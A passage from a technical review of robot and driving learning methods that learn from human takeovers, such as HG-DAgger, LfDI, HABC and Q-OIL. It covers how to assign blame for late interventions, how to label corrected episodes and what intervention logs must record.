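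Reaction time also depends on how quickly a failure develops. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had 20 people supervise a simulated car that began to drift without warning, sometimes sharply and sometimes slowly. For each extra second before the car would leave the road, people took about 0.64 seconds longer to react. The table shows the reaction times the fitted line predicts for three of the failures, and converts them to steps for a learner that acts ten times a second.

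| Time until the car leaves the road | Average reaction time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 11 |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 27 |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 42 |

A stretch that fits the sharp failures would therefore be about a quarter as long as one that fits the slow failures. Measuring each operator's usual delay would help only a little, because for failures of the same severity, about 61% of the variation came from the same person reacting differently from trial to trial, and 35% from differences between people.

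Distraction adds to the delay. In a study by Mole and colleagues, people doing an auditory memory task reacted 0.19 seconds later on average and less consistently. They could still watch the road, but a supervisor who looks away may react much later.

Some supervisors see the error and wait to find out whether the learner will recover. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same recorded runs of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants could step in once per run by giving the robot a new waypoint. Novices stepped in earliest, while people with more experience gave the robot time to recover. One participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, which would be 100 to 200 steps at ten steps a second.

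Only five participants were highly experienced, and the analysis overstates its certainty by treating each person's four decisions as independent. Still, waiting to take over was sometimes justified, since in one of the four tunnels the robot explored more on its own than with human help.

The remaining cause is that some errors become visible only when they add up. Mole and colleagues found that people reacted to slow drifts later but with more time to spare, as they would if they were adding up a small error over time. Such summing would also fit the evidence that takeovers tend to follow falling progress, and it again leaves unclear whether to blame one early action or the whole stretch.

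### What a late takeover costs

Zhu and colleagues tested how late takeovers affect HG-DAgger using Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body that has to move without falling. A program acted as the supervisor because the body is too hard for people to control. The training sets contained the same number of expert steps but differed in how late the takeovers came.

| Average delay | Reward | Early termination, relative to low delay |
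|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 3,714 | 2.0 |
| High | 3,343 | 3.1 |

HG-DAgger trains only on the human's corrections, so mistakes about which actions were to blame can't explain the decline. More likely, late takeovers worsen its tendency to train the AI to recover from errors rather than avoid them.

An expert can also take over too early. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one robot policy on expert data that began at six different points in a drawer task. With the same number of expert actions, the success rate after training was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when it took over at step 80. The robot struggled to grasp an object at an unfamiliar angle, so when the expert took over immediately, much of the data covered steps the robot could already do. The expert was a program that could finish the task from wherever it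 took over, which a person might not be able to do.

A delayed takeover can also fail to prevent a crash. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), an automatic trigger hands a car over to an expert when a collision looks likely. Delaying the handover by 0.3 seconds raised the collision rate from 11.1% to 28.0%, while earlier handovers brought no clear improvement. The higher figure includes crashes during the delay, so it measures the danger of waiting rather than the quality of the training data.

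### Learning from Delayed Interventions

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), looks for the costly steps within a long window. It assumes that the supervisor has a private cost c* for each action in each state, and takes over when

c*(s, a), summed over the last w steps, > α.

The window w might be 30 steps, and α is the supervisor's tolerance. A distracted or patient supervisor has a higher α and takes over later.

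The log contains neither c* nor α. After each takeover, the supervisor therefore rates how far things had gone, and LfDI uses the rating as α:

| Rating | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight deviation |
| 2 | A mistake that would cause a crash within 10 steps, a marked slowdown or a clear missed opportunity |
| 3 | A critical state that will end the episode unless someone acts immediately |
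| 4 | Too late: the learner has crashed, or the supervisor can't prevent the episode from ending |

People are poor at estimating a delay in steps, but they usually know afterwards whether they were late. They can also give the ratings after all the data have been collected.

#### Comparing segments

LfDI compares segments of w steps that end in a takeover with segments that don't. Suppose one segment ends in a takeover with a rating of 3, and another passes without a takeover when the tolerance is 2. The first segment's total cost must be more than 3 and the second's no more than 2, so the first is worse. If instead the takeover has a rating of 1 and the other segment passes under a tolerance of 3, either could have the higher total cost, so LfDI doesn't rank them.

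From these comparisons, LfDI learns a cost c(s, a) for each step. If C₁ and C₂ are the summed costs of two segments, the modeled probability that the first is worse is

P = e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂).

Training adjusts the step costs to make P high when the first segment ended in a takeover and the second didn't. P follows the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers also use to learn rewards from people's choices between two clips of behavior.

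The comparisons leave a lot open, since many different step costs can give the same ranking of segments. LfDI therefore adds a second loss based on the supervisor's own actions. It adds random noise ε to a corrective action a_E and trains the cost to match the size of the noise:

(c(s, a_E + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

An action close to the supervisor's then has a cost near zero, and the cost rises with distance from that action. Finally, LfDI trains the policy to copy the corrections where they exist and to choose low-cost actions in every state. This can guide the learner at step 30, where no one demonstrated an action.

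#### How the blame can reach step 30

To apply this to the peg episode, suppose there are only three kinds of step, each with its own cost. LfDI compares the 30-step segment before the takeover, steps 20 to 49, with two segments that the supervisor let pass under the same tolerance. One is a good approach from another episode. In the other, the arm started to one side, drifted in the same way for 19 steps and then recovered.

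| Kind of step | Before the takeover | Good approach | Harmless drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound movement | 10 | 30 | 11 |
| Wrong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The comparison with the good approach shows that the wrong turn and the drift together are worse than 20 sound movements. This rules out the sound steps as the source of the error but doesn't show whether the turn or the drift was at fault. In the comparison with the harmless drift, the 19 drift steps cancel out, leaving one wrong turn against one sound movement, so the wrong turn must be worse.

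If a sound movement costs 0, and the wrong turn and each drift step cost 0.1, P is 0.88 for the comparison with the good approach but only 0.52 for the one with the harmless drift. Raising the cost of drift wouldn't improve the second probability, because both segments in that comparison contain the same amount of drift. Raising the cost of the wrong turn at step 30 to 1.5, which is 15 times the cost of a drift step, increases the two probabilities to 0.97 and 0.82.

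All this depends on the data including the harmless drift. If the arm drifts only after a wrong turn, LfDI can't tell whether the supervisor objected to the drift or the turn. It also ignores errors from before the window, so it would miss the mistake if the supervisor waited 10 seconds to take over. And because supervisors rate only their takeovers, LfDI can treat a stretch that nobody was watching as one that the supervisor tolerated.

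#### Results with human supervisors

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors in three simple driving simulations. In Highway, the goal is to drive as far as possible in 500 steps on a busy four-lane road. In the other two, the car has to get through a roundabout or turn left across traffic. An episode ends early if the car crashes, leaves the road or, where there is oncoming traffic, drives on the wrong side.

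| | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL (altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance | 928 | 510 | 130 |
| Highway: terminated early | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout: completed | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Roundabout: terminated early | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection: completed | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| Intersection: terminated early | 40% | 45% | 44% |

LfDI's large gain was on Highway. At the intersection, it completed the turn no more often than HG-DAgger, and its lead in safety was only slightly larger than the usual variation in the results. On Humanoid, with 150 simulated takeovers, LfDI earned a reward of 3,863, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 3,739 for another method that learned costs from direct comparisons of clips. The scores of LfDI and this last method are too close to show which is better.

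Highway also had the most takeovers, which Zhu and colleagues think partly explains the result. People had to rate each of its more than 2,200 takeovers, compared with roughly 800 to 1,000 in each of the other two simulations. Each rating takes little effort, but HG-DAgger doesn't require any.

Variants of LfDI on Highway help to show where the gain comes from:

| Version | Distance | Terminated early |
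|---|---|---|
| Several cost functions combined | 970 | 28% |
| Standard LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| No extra unsupervised drives | 833 | 50% |
| Planned tolerance in place of the supervisor's rating | 706 | 58% |
| No loss from noisy expert actions | 381 | 99% |

The unsupervised drives are extra data in which every early termination automatically counts as a 4. HG-DAgger can't use them, so the fairest comparison is 833 against 510, still a clear win for LfDI. The ratings matter too, although LfDI beat HG-DAgger even when it used only the tolerance the experimenters had asked the supervisor to aim for. The loss from noisy expert actions matters most, but a baseline trained with that loss and no comparisons did just as badly on distance (381), so the method needs both the loss and the comparisons.

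The EIL result is weaker evidence about EIL than it seems, because Zhu and colleagues tried bad stretches of 5 and 30 steps instead of the 15 that Spencer and colleagues used. Performance was poor when they labeled all 30 steps as bad, and also when they labeled every step outside the bad stretch as good. They settled on labeling only the steps outside the 30-step window as good, and presumably labeled the last 5 steps as bad and left the rest of the window unlabeled.

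Even so, the car drove faster than with any other method and never finished a Highway drive. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the good labels, because a late takeover can leave real errors labeled good. That is plausible, but the same altered EIL terminated early less often than HG-DAgger at the roundabout. The trouble with the 30-step stretch is still evidence that a long window contains both good and bad steps.

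An automatic estimate of lateness might replace some of the ratings. In TimelyDAgger, the robot decides when to ask for help, and Zhao and colleagues adjust its threshold after each handover. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the robot asks for help sooner next time. If the robot would have done the same as the expert, it waits longer. This improved the success rate on both tasks they tested. They didn't use reversals to assign blame, and an estimate based on them would miss late takeovers in which the expert has nothing to reverse.

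### Moving the correction back in time

A driving system can also learn from late takeovers if it is given a better action to copy in the seconds before them. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this with 11,162 takeovers recorded on roads in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Their system plans a six-second path ten times a second. For moments before a takeover, they shifted the driver's later maneuver earlier by half a second, one second and so on. They added the system's own planned paths and random variations on those paths, in case the takeover had been unnecessary.

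A neural network then scored all these candidate paths. It learned to favor those closest to what the car went on to do, but training gave that goal much less weight in the six seconds before a takeover. Within that window, another loss lowered the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives. The driving model copied a new path only if it outscored the recorded one by a set margin, and otherwise kept the original. The training targets can therefore change only within the six-second window, and not all of them have to.

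In test scenes reconstructed from real drives, the success rate rose from 70.87% to 81.60%. Copying the logs as recorded raised it only to 75.30%, which suggests that drivers' late or unnecessary reactions were limiting what the model could learn. Moving a maneuver earlier suits driving better than the peg task, because a lane change often works just as well two seconds sooner. In the peg task, the movements that bring a badly placed peg back to the hole at step 50 could push a well-placed one away at step 30.

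When there is no earlier maneuver to copy, a model can learn from words instead. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a driving model that describes what it should do before it acts. For the second before each takeover, they train it on a warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision, but not on a driving action. Together with a later stage of reinforcement learning, this increased the average time to collision by 11.76% over the model they started from. Their takeovers come from a program with fixed triggers, so a one-second window may be too short for takeovers by human supervisors.

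### Predicting takeovers from the current state

A learner can also avoid takeovers by predicting them, which doesn't require anyone to mark the faulty step. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) did this in *LaND* with a small wheeled robot on sidewalks. A person walked nearby and took over when the robot hit something or turned into a street or driveway, or was about to do either. The training data covered 17.4 km and included 1,926 takeovers.

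LaND's neural network receives the current camera image and a planned sequence of H steering actions, and predicts the probability that a human will be in control at each of those steps. The robot compares many sequences, chooses the one with the lowest sum of probabilities, carries out its first action and plans again. In training, LaND treats every step after a takeover as under human control, so an early takeover raises the sum more than a late one. With H = 8, a takeover predicted with certainty at the third step adds 6 to the sum, and one at the seventh step adds 2.

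Comparing the likely outcomes of different actions shows which turn was wrong. If turning left from a given position usually leads to a takeover and going straight doesn't, the left turn gets the higher cost, even if the robot's position looks harmless just after it. In the peg episode, the forecast would have to reach at least 20 steps ahead to connect the wrong turn at step 30 with the takeover at step 50.

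On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 meters between takeovers. A cloned policy averaged 13.4 meters, even though Kahn and colleagues had removed the data within 2 meters of each takeover from its training set. A reinforcement learning method with a reward of −1 for each takeover and 0 otherwise, much like RLIF's, averaged 2.0 meters on the same data. Kahn and colleagues couldn't reproduce the rival methods exactly, and this method's algorithm was older than RLIF's, so its poor result is weak evidence about the reward itself. The takeovers also followed obvious and consistent failures, which makes them easier to predict than most takeovers.

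#### WHIRL: keeping the prediction out of the reward

WHIRL, a system for training a robot hand with 16 joints, predicts only one step ahead. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, have the operator press a pedal to take control. From the current state and a proposed action, a neural network predicts the next state, the reward, whether the episode will end, and the probability that the pedal will be down at the next step. When WHIRL trains the policy, it adds a bonus for actions with a high value of

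predicted reward − chance of the episode ending − 0.4 × chance of a takeover − uncertainty.

The action values Q, which also guide the policy, use the other predictions but not the chance of a takeover. Yin and colleagues exclude that chance because it reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger. If it were part of the reward, value learning would carry the effect of those habits back to every earlier step. If an operator disliked one way of approaching an object, their takeovers could then lower the estimated value of the whole route to it.

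This choice also removes the way RLIF's penalty reaches an early mistake. At step 49 of the peg episode, WHIRL would predict a takeover and penalize the action. The wrong turn at step 30 would get no penalty, because the chance of a takeover at the next step is close to zero. If the prediction were part of the reward, WHIRL's discount factor of 0.97 would carry about 56% of the penalty from step 49 back to step 30. Instead, WHIRL has to learn about an early error from the task reward, which is hard if the operator keeps rescuing the episode.

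The design by Yin and colleagues leaves the task reward and the values based on it unchanged, but it does not leave the best policy unchanged, although they say it does. The policy gives up some value to avoid takeovers unless the weight of 0.4 is set to zero.

Short-range prediction was more reasonable here because the operator took over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace, or had dropped the object or lost its grip. WHIRL succeeded in 85% to 100% of unaided trials on five tasks, 15 to 30 percentage points more than a version without the predictive model. But the predictive model has several other uses, so those figures don't measure how much the takeover prediction contributed.

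To test that, Yin and colleagues set the weight on takeovers to zero and kept everything else the same. On both tasks they tried, picking up a LEGO piece and pulling a drawer, the full system was the first to need almost no human control. The version with zero weight took longer, and the one without any predictive model took longest. On the drawer task, the full system was briefly worse at the start, probably because it had seen too few takeovers to predict them well.

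Each result comes from one training run with one operator, who knew which version was running. The ablation supports using the prediction to choose actions, but Yin and colleagues didn't test a version with the prediction in the reward, so their case for keeping it out rests on the argument about operators' habits. That argument is strongest when operators take over promptly and for inconsistent reasons. With a consistent supervisor who takes over late, letting the penalty spread backward would probably do more good than harm.

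## Blaming or crediting the whole episode

Many systems also record whether each episode succeeded. WHIRL, for example, relies on this kind of task reward to learn about early errors. But after a person takes over, the result comes from two controllers, and it is unclear which deserves the credit. If the peg goes in after a rescue, rewarding every step also rewards the wrong turn that made the rescue necessary, while blaming every step of a failed attempt also blames the person who tried to help.

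### Three parts of an episode and two possible outcomes

The two changes of control divide the peg episode into three parts. The table shows what the learner would learn from each label. The failure column is for a hypothetical case in which the peg jammed at step 80 instead of going in.

| Part | "Success" | "Failure" | No outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover (steps 0–49) | Rewards the sound approach, but also the wrong turn and the drift | Blames the wrong turn and the drift, but also 30 sound steps | Teaches nothing about the mistake |
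| Correction (50–58) | Credits the learner with the supervisor's work | Blames a correction that may have been good | Leaves a demonstration to copy |
| After the correction (59–80) | Fair, since the learner finished alone | Fair, though it doesn't show which step went wrong | Wastes evidence of what the learner can do alone |

The last part, steps 59 to 80, is the easiest to label. If a value estimate is supposed to measure the learner's chance of succeeding alone from a given state, these steps are a fair sample, while steps 0 to 49 show only what happens when someone is ready to step in.

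Blaming every step of a failed episode is a problem even when nobody takes over. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) uses the example of sandwich-making robots. If every frame of a failed episode gets a value of zero, a model learns that a good start predicts failure. *ValueFormer* instead has a person mark the stage at which the episode went wrong. The labels rise as in a successful episode until that stage, then decay. Of five label shapes, this one gave the lowest validation error. But each model was scored against its own labels, so the result shows that these labels are easier to learn, not that they are more accurate. The comparison also did not include the all-zero label.

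### Labeling only what follows the last takeover

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, use the division by controller as a credit rule. VLAs are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their method, HABC, treats each kind of step differently:

- If nobody takes over, every step gets the episode's outcome.
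- If someone does, only the learner's steps after the last takeover get the outcome.
- The correction never gets the outcome. The policy copies it, and successful corrections also help to train an estimate of how many steps remain.
- The learner's earlier steps stay in the store of past data without an outcome label.

The outcome labels train a second estimate, p, the chance of success from each state. Together, the two estimates determine how strongly the policy copies each of its own successful steps:

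weight = 1 + tanh((1 − p) A_v + p A_e).

A_v is the change in the log-odds of success over the step. A_e is positive if the step reduced the expected number of remaining steps by more than one. Suppose a step slightly improves the chance of success but wastes time, with A_v = 0.2 and A_e = −0.5. Its weight is 1.06 when success is unlikely (p = 0.2) and 0.59 when success is likely (p = 0.9). Speed therefore affects the weight mainly once the task is going well. Failed learner steps have a weight of zero, but they still lower p for the states in which they occurred.

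In the peg episode, HABC would learn from the outcome only at steps 59 to 80. It would not use the correction as a demonstration, because it requires at least ten human-controlled steps in a 50-step window and this correction has nine.

#### The experiments and the missing ablation

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot that had to zip a marker into a pouch, put a bottle in a paper bag, and pack three snacks into a drawstring pouch. Training started from 200 demonstrations per task, and each round added 100 episodes. The table gives success rates over 50 trials.

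| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC after three rounds | Best HABC policy after more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The last column overstates the results somewhat because it shows only the best of several policies. On the snack task, the gain after three rounds is 11 successes against 6, which could be luck. The other gains are large.

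No experiment isolates the credit rule. Fang and colleagues cite a comparison in which HABC without the speed estimate did better on all three tasks than a baseline that ignores changes of control. But the baseline also uses a different value estimate and discards learner steps that score below a cutoff, which removed 73% to 81% of all learner steps. The credit rule may have helped, but keeping more data may have helped too. A fair test would run HABC twice and change only the labels on the steps before takeovers.

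Another baseline copied an equal mix of demonstrations and corrections, with none of the learner's own steps. It did worse than its starting policy on two of the three tasks. *FailPoint-X* (2026) reports a similar decline. Training on takeover data improved recovery from failures, but the success rate from normal starting positions fell from 43.9% to 14.0%, partly because the robot became slower and ran out of time. Some record of ordinary, successful behavior therefore seems worth keeping.

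### What the learner loses without a label before the takeover

Leaving the steps before a takeover unlabeled avoids rewarding the mistake, but it also leaves many failures uncounted. In the HABC experiments, operators rescued about half of the failing episodes. At the starting success rate of 36% on the pencil pouch task, 100 episodes would include 36 unaided successes, 32 unaided failures and 32 rescues. If the rescues add no labels at the start of the episode, 36 of the 68 labeled episodes succeed, and the estimated chance of success from the start is 53% instead of 36%.

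HABC's use of log-odds happens to limit the damage. Removing half of all failures doubles the odds of success in every state, and a constant factor cancels when A_v compares one state with the next. But the factor is constant only if operators rescue every kind of failure equally often. If they nearly always step in after a wrong turn of the wrist but let other failures run, the wrong turn rarely appears in a labeled failure. The rule then overestimates the chance of success after the mistakes that people respond to most.

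The rescued episodes may also contain little else to label. Fang and colleagues write that the operator takes over and completes the task, so the learner takes no steps after the correction.

#### Ending the credit at the takeover

*TORL-VLA* (2026), a system for tasks such as closing a latch, labels the steps before a takeover. It keeps two value estimates. The first is an ordinary estimate of task reward, which includes success after a rescue. The second covers only events up to the takeover and assigns a penalty of 1 to the learner's last block of ten actions, which lasts about half a second.

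In the peg episode, the second estimate would give the block from step 40 to 49 a value of −1. If the wrong turn always led to this takeover, value learning would pass about 90% of that penalty back to the block that starts at step 30. The successful ending at step 80 couldn't cancel the penalty.

The latch data show why the ordinary estimate isn't enough. It gave the learner's actions just before a takeover an average value of 0.25 and its other actions 0.33, so most of the credit for rescued episodes was still reaching the actions that made the takeover necessary. The second estimate gave them −1.00 and 0.07. This near-perfect separation is less impressive than it looks because the researchers measured it on the training data, using the same takeover boundaries as in training.

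The ablation is better evidence. The robot succeeded in 89 of 90 trials across three subtasks with the second estimate, and in 81 without it. During the last 100 training episodes on the latch, 29% needed no takeover with the estimate, compared with 11% without it. The second estimate both cuts off later success and adds a penalty, so the ablation doesn't show which matters more.

*ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu et al., 2026) uses a weaker label. It divides a long task into stages and trains a model to predict how much progress the robot makes between two images. For images from the same stage before a takeover, the model has to predict negative progress, but the training doesn't specify how negative, so the same label can fit a robot that is stuck and one that is undoing its work. For images from the correction, the target is the actual number of steps between them. The negative label is stricter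 about when the trouble started, because it applies from the beginning of the stage. In the peg episode, it would cover the whole approach if the stage began at step 0, but only the end of the approach if the stage began at step 25.

Sa and colleagues tested a more selective approach on their sandwich robot. They compared two policies trained on the same episodes, one that copied all the learner's steps and one that left out the steps a failure detector had flagged. The first completed 14 of 20 sandwiches and the second completed 17 of 20, a difference they acknowledge could be due to chance.

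### How π∗0.6 labels learner steps and corrections

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, keeps the whole episode. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, train a value function on how every episode ended, including episodes with corrections. It predicts how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. They then score each learner action by its advantage:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value after those steps − value now.

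Each step before success has a reward of −1, so the advantage is positive if the expected finishing time moves earlier and negative if it moves later. A threshold is set so that about 40% of the steps in the robot's own attempts count as positive. The policy trains on all the steps, each with a text label that reads "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". In use, it always gets the positive label, which steers it toward the better actions it has seen. Corrections get the positive label whatever their estimated advantage.

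The robot acts 50 times a second, so it looks one second ahead. For an arm that takes ten steps a second, the same period is ten steps. Suppose the value function expects the peg to go in at step 60 until the wrong turn, at step 100 after it, and at step 80 once the correction is complete:

| Steps | Expected finish, now and ten steps later | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 60, then 60 | 0 |
| 21–30 | 60, then 100 | −40 |
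| 31–40 | 100, then 100 | 0 |
| 41–49 | 100, then between 98 and 80 | +2 to +20 |
| 50–58 (correction) | Not used | Always positive |
| 59–80 | 80, then 80 | 0 |

The method finds the real mistake even though the takeover came 20 steps later and the episode succeeded. However, it also assigns blame to the nine sound steps before the mistake, and it depends on a value function that drops as soon as the wrist is badly turned. It goes wrong in steps 41 to 49, where the arm is still drifting but the ten-step lookahead extends into the correction, so the learner gets credit for the supervisor's recovery. Gu and colleagues prevent this by ending the lookahead at the takeover, which here would bring the advantage of steps 41 to 49 back to zero.

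Human corrections also affect the value function. For an espresso-making task, Amin and colleagues collected 414 episodes without corrections and 429 with them. A value function trained on both partly predicts how long the task takes with a person helping, so a mistake that operators fix quickly will appear to add little time.

Amin and colleagues say that labeling corrections as positive assumes experts always correct well, and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses the same rule for a humanoid shop robot. In the Q-OIL study, the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so the rule probably labels some poor actions as positive.

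The full method more than doubled the number of successful espressos and folded items of mixed laundry per hour. On a simpler task, folding T-shirts and shorts, it raised output by 50% over two rounds with no corrections, so learning from outcomes can evidently work well without takeovers. Amin and colleagues say they found the forced positive label useful but report no comparison without it.

### Ending the episode when the correction ends

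*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of who deserves credit or blame for the final outcome. After taking over, the operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current part of the task, at which point the episode ends. In the peg episode, the supervisor would back the arm away from the hole and insert the peg, and steps 59 to 80 would never happen.

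The team stops because, in a long task, the starting point for each part depends on how the previous part went. After a correction, the robot continues from a position that it reached partly through human skill and might rarely reach alone. Corrections to later parts of the task would then be less useful, so the team would rather spend the time on fresh episodes.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a simulated assembly task. Operators corrected the robot in the usual way, without first moving it back, and the episode then either ended or continued. Success improved faster with more data when episodes ended early. The policy copies only the human's steps from corrected episodes, so letting an episode continue could add only further corrections. This suggests that those later corrections were worth less, but the experiment didn't test how to label the learner's own steps.

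With both rules, a real robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after 5 hours of data. An earlier system had reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, though on a different robot. This supports the overall approach, but it can't show how much of the result came from ending episodes early.

RaC stops early, which gives up the only learner steps that HABC labels in a corrected episode. The two choices are less contradictory than they seem, because the methods use states differently. A value estimate for the state at step 59 is valid however the arm got there, so HABC can use it. A method that only copies actions gets less from a state the learner will seldom meet. Stopping early does lose useful evidence about whether the learner could carry on after the correction.

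### What the log has to contain

A video of the episode and a final "success" are too little for any of these rules. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that every step should record who acted, why control changed, and which later outcomes may count as evidence about that step. The rules need at least the following:

| Record | Why the rules need it |
|---|---|
| Who was in control at each step | To separate learner steps from corrections |
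| When control changed, in both directions | To find the last takeover, end a lookahead or end an episode |
| The action the learner proposed | To compare it with what the human did |
| The action the robot carried out | To know what caused the result |
| The outcome and when it occurred | To label the steps that the learner completed alone |
| Why control changed | To exclude handovers that had nothing to do with an error |

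The proposed and executed actions can differ in ways that a simple "human in control" flag hides. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) models people who only nudge the robot. The executed action is then a blend,

executed = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × person's preferred action.

Suppose the robot is turning its wrist 10 degrees to the left, the person wants 10 degrees to the right, and α is 0.3. The wrist turns 4 degrees to the left. A system that copies the executed action as a human correction would learn to keep turning the wrong way. If the log includes both actions and α, the system can infer that the person wanted a turn to the right.

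*I3L* (2026) keeps a nearly complete record. It stores the learner's proposals, the executed commands and a label that distinguishes demonstrations, corrections, ordinary learner steps and the 15 frames before each takeover. Because the log includes the proposals and commands, researchers can later try a different pre-takeover window without collecting new data.

People may hesitate or move abruptly as they take over, so even an accurate time for the change of control may not mark the start of useful human behavior. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) copies a 30-step sequence (about one second) only if a human controlled all of it, which excludes any correction shorter than a second. Fang and colleagues warn that errors in the recorded boundaries would corrupt HABC's estimates. If the takeover were missing from the peg episode's log, HABC would label all 81 steps a success, including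 the wrong turn at step 30.

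## What the human's own actions say about the error

When a supervisor takes over, the learner also sees what the supervisor does next. HG-DAgger copies the correction, which assumes the correction was right for that state. But a correction can also be a way out of a state the learner should never have reached, or evidence of which aspect of its behavior the supervisor disliked.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 72 km/h (20 meters per second) and can brake at 8 meters per second squared, so it needs 25 meters to stop. The safety driver takes over and brakes with 15 meters left, and the car hits the queue at about 45 km/h. If there was no room to steer around the queue, nobody could have done better from that position, but a learner that copies the driver's braking will crash in the same way.

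| How the learner interprets the braking | What it learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The right action in that state | Brake hard 15 meters from a queue | Braking has to start at least 25 meters away |
| An attempt to escape a bad state | Don't be 15 meters from a queue at this speed | Which earlier action led there |
| Evidence about what was wrong | The speed was wrong, since the driver braked without steering | When the car should have slowed down |

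Copying also depends heavily on how well the supervisor acts.

### How good are people's corrections?

Teegavarapu and colleagues used the reference policies from their pilot study to score people's corrections. They converted the value of each action into the number of steps left until success, then divided that number by the steps left after the reference policy's choice. If the reference policy would finish in 20 steps and a person's action increases that to 30, the ratio is 1.5. The mean ratio was 3.16 for people's actions during takeovers, 1.91 for their demonstrations and 1.00 for the reference policy.

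Each score covers one action followed by the reference policy, so a ratio of 3.16 doesn't mean that corrections took three times as long as necessary. With 20 steps to go, a step in the wrong direction and another to undo it give a ratio of only 1.1. The average is probably high because many corrections came near the goal, where a few lost steps raise the ratio sharply, because some actions were hard to undo, or because the learned values were wrong for unfamiliar actions.

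The team also scored each whole correction by dividing the number of steps closer to success it brought the arm by the number of steps it took. A ten-step correction that cuts the remaining steps from 40 to 34 scores 0.6, and one that increases them from 40 to 45 scores −0.5. By this measure, 83% of corrections made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% left the arm farther from success than when the person took over.

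Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that people and learners also tended to solve the task differently, such as by grasping an object from the left or from the right. In the states where people had made corrections, the learner's final policy chose other actions, and those actions had higher reference values than the corrections. Yet both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. A learner that copies the corrections may therefore mix the two solutions, and a grasp between left and right could miss the object.

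The quality scores can penalize good actions that differ from what the reference policy would do. If that policy always grasps from the right, a good approach from the left scores as a detour. The scores therefore probably exaggerate how poor the corrections were. The same bias affects demonstrations, so it doesn't easily explain why corrections scored worse. Corrections may have scored worse because they start from awkward positions, which are hard for people and may also be unfamiliar to the reference policy.

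### Q-OIL: a bonus for the supervisor's actions

Q-OIL, the team's algorithm, treats a correction as a hint about what to try:

1. The learner acts, and the supervisor takes over when necessary. Success earns a reward of 1, and each step under the supervisor's control earns a small bonus b.
2. One value estimate, Q_task, learns from the task reward alone.
3. Another estimate, Q_bonus, includes the bonus for the current step but uses Q_task for everything after it.
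4. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_bonus. It also copies the corrections, but with a small weight.

The two estimates move toward these targets, where b is zero on the learner's own steps:

Q_task(s, a) = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_bonus(s, a) = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The peg episode shows why Q-OIL needs both. Suppose the wrong turn at step 30 leads to a rescue and success at step 80, while the correct turn would lead to success at step 60. Suppose also that the learner has come to favor the supervisor's actions at steps 50 to 58, so it expects their bonuses in future. With the team's main settings, b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, the values at step 30 are:

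| Action at step 30 | One estimate that includes the bonus | Q-OIL's two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Correct turn | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With a single estimate, nine small bonuses are enough to give the wrong turn a higher estimated value than the correct one. Q-OIL keeps the bonus on the corrected steps. At step 50, it raises the value of the supervisor's action from 0.74 to about 0.77, so the learner will favor that action unless it estimates that another would finish more than three steps sooner.

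In the 20 × 20 grid mentioned earlier, the learner got stuck with a single estimate, but with two estimates the values rose steadily toward the goal.

The size of the bonus matters too. In the peg example, a bonus of 0.01 would raise the wrong turn to only 0.68, so the correct turn would still score higher. When Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on simulated tasks, the version with a single estimate got worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL's success rate stayed about the same across the range.

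Q-OIL prevents the takeover from rewarding the wrong turn, but it doesn't use the takeover to penalize it. The learner has to discover from the task reward that the wrong turn wastes 20 steps. RLIF penalizes the behavior that leads to a takeover, but gives no credit for the correction.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus leaves no lasting bias, because corrected steps make up a shrinking share of the training data as takeovers become rarer. Their argument doesn't apply to the copying in step 4, which keeps a fixed weight and always draws on corrections. If the supervisor's solution is worse than the learner's, the copying will still pull the learner somewhat toward it.

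#### Results on real robots

With one person supervising, a robot arm learned to put a pen in a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

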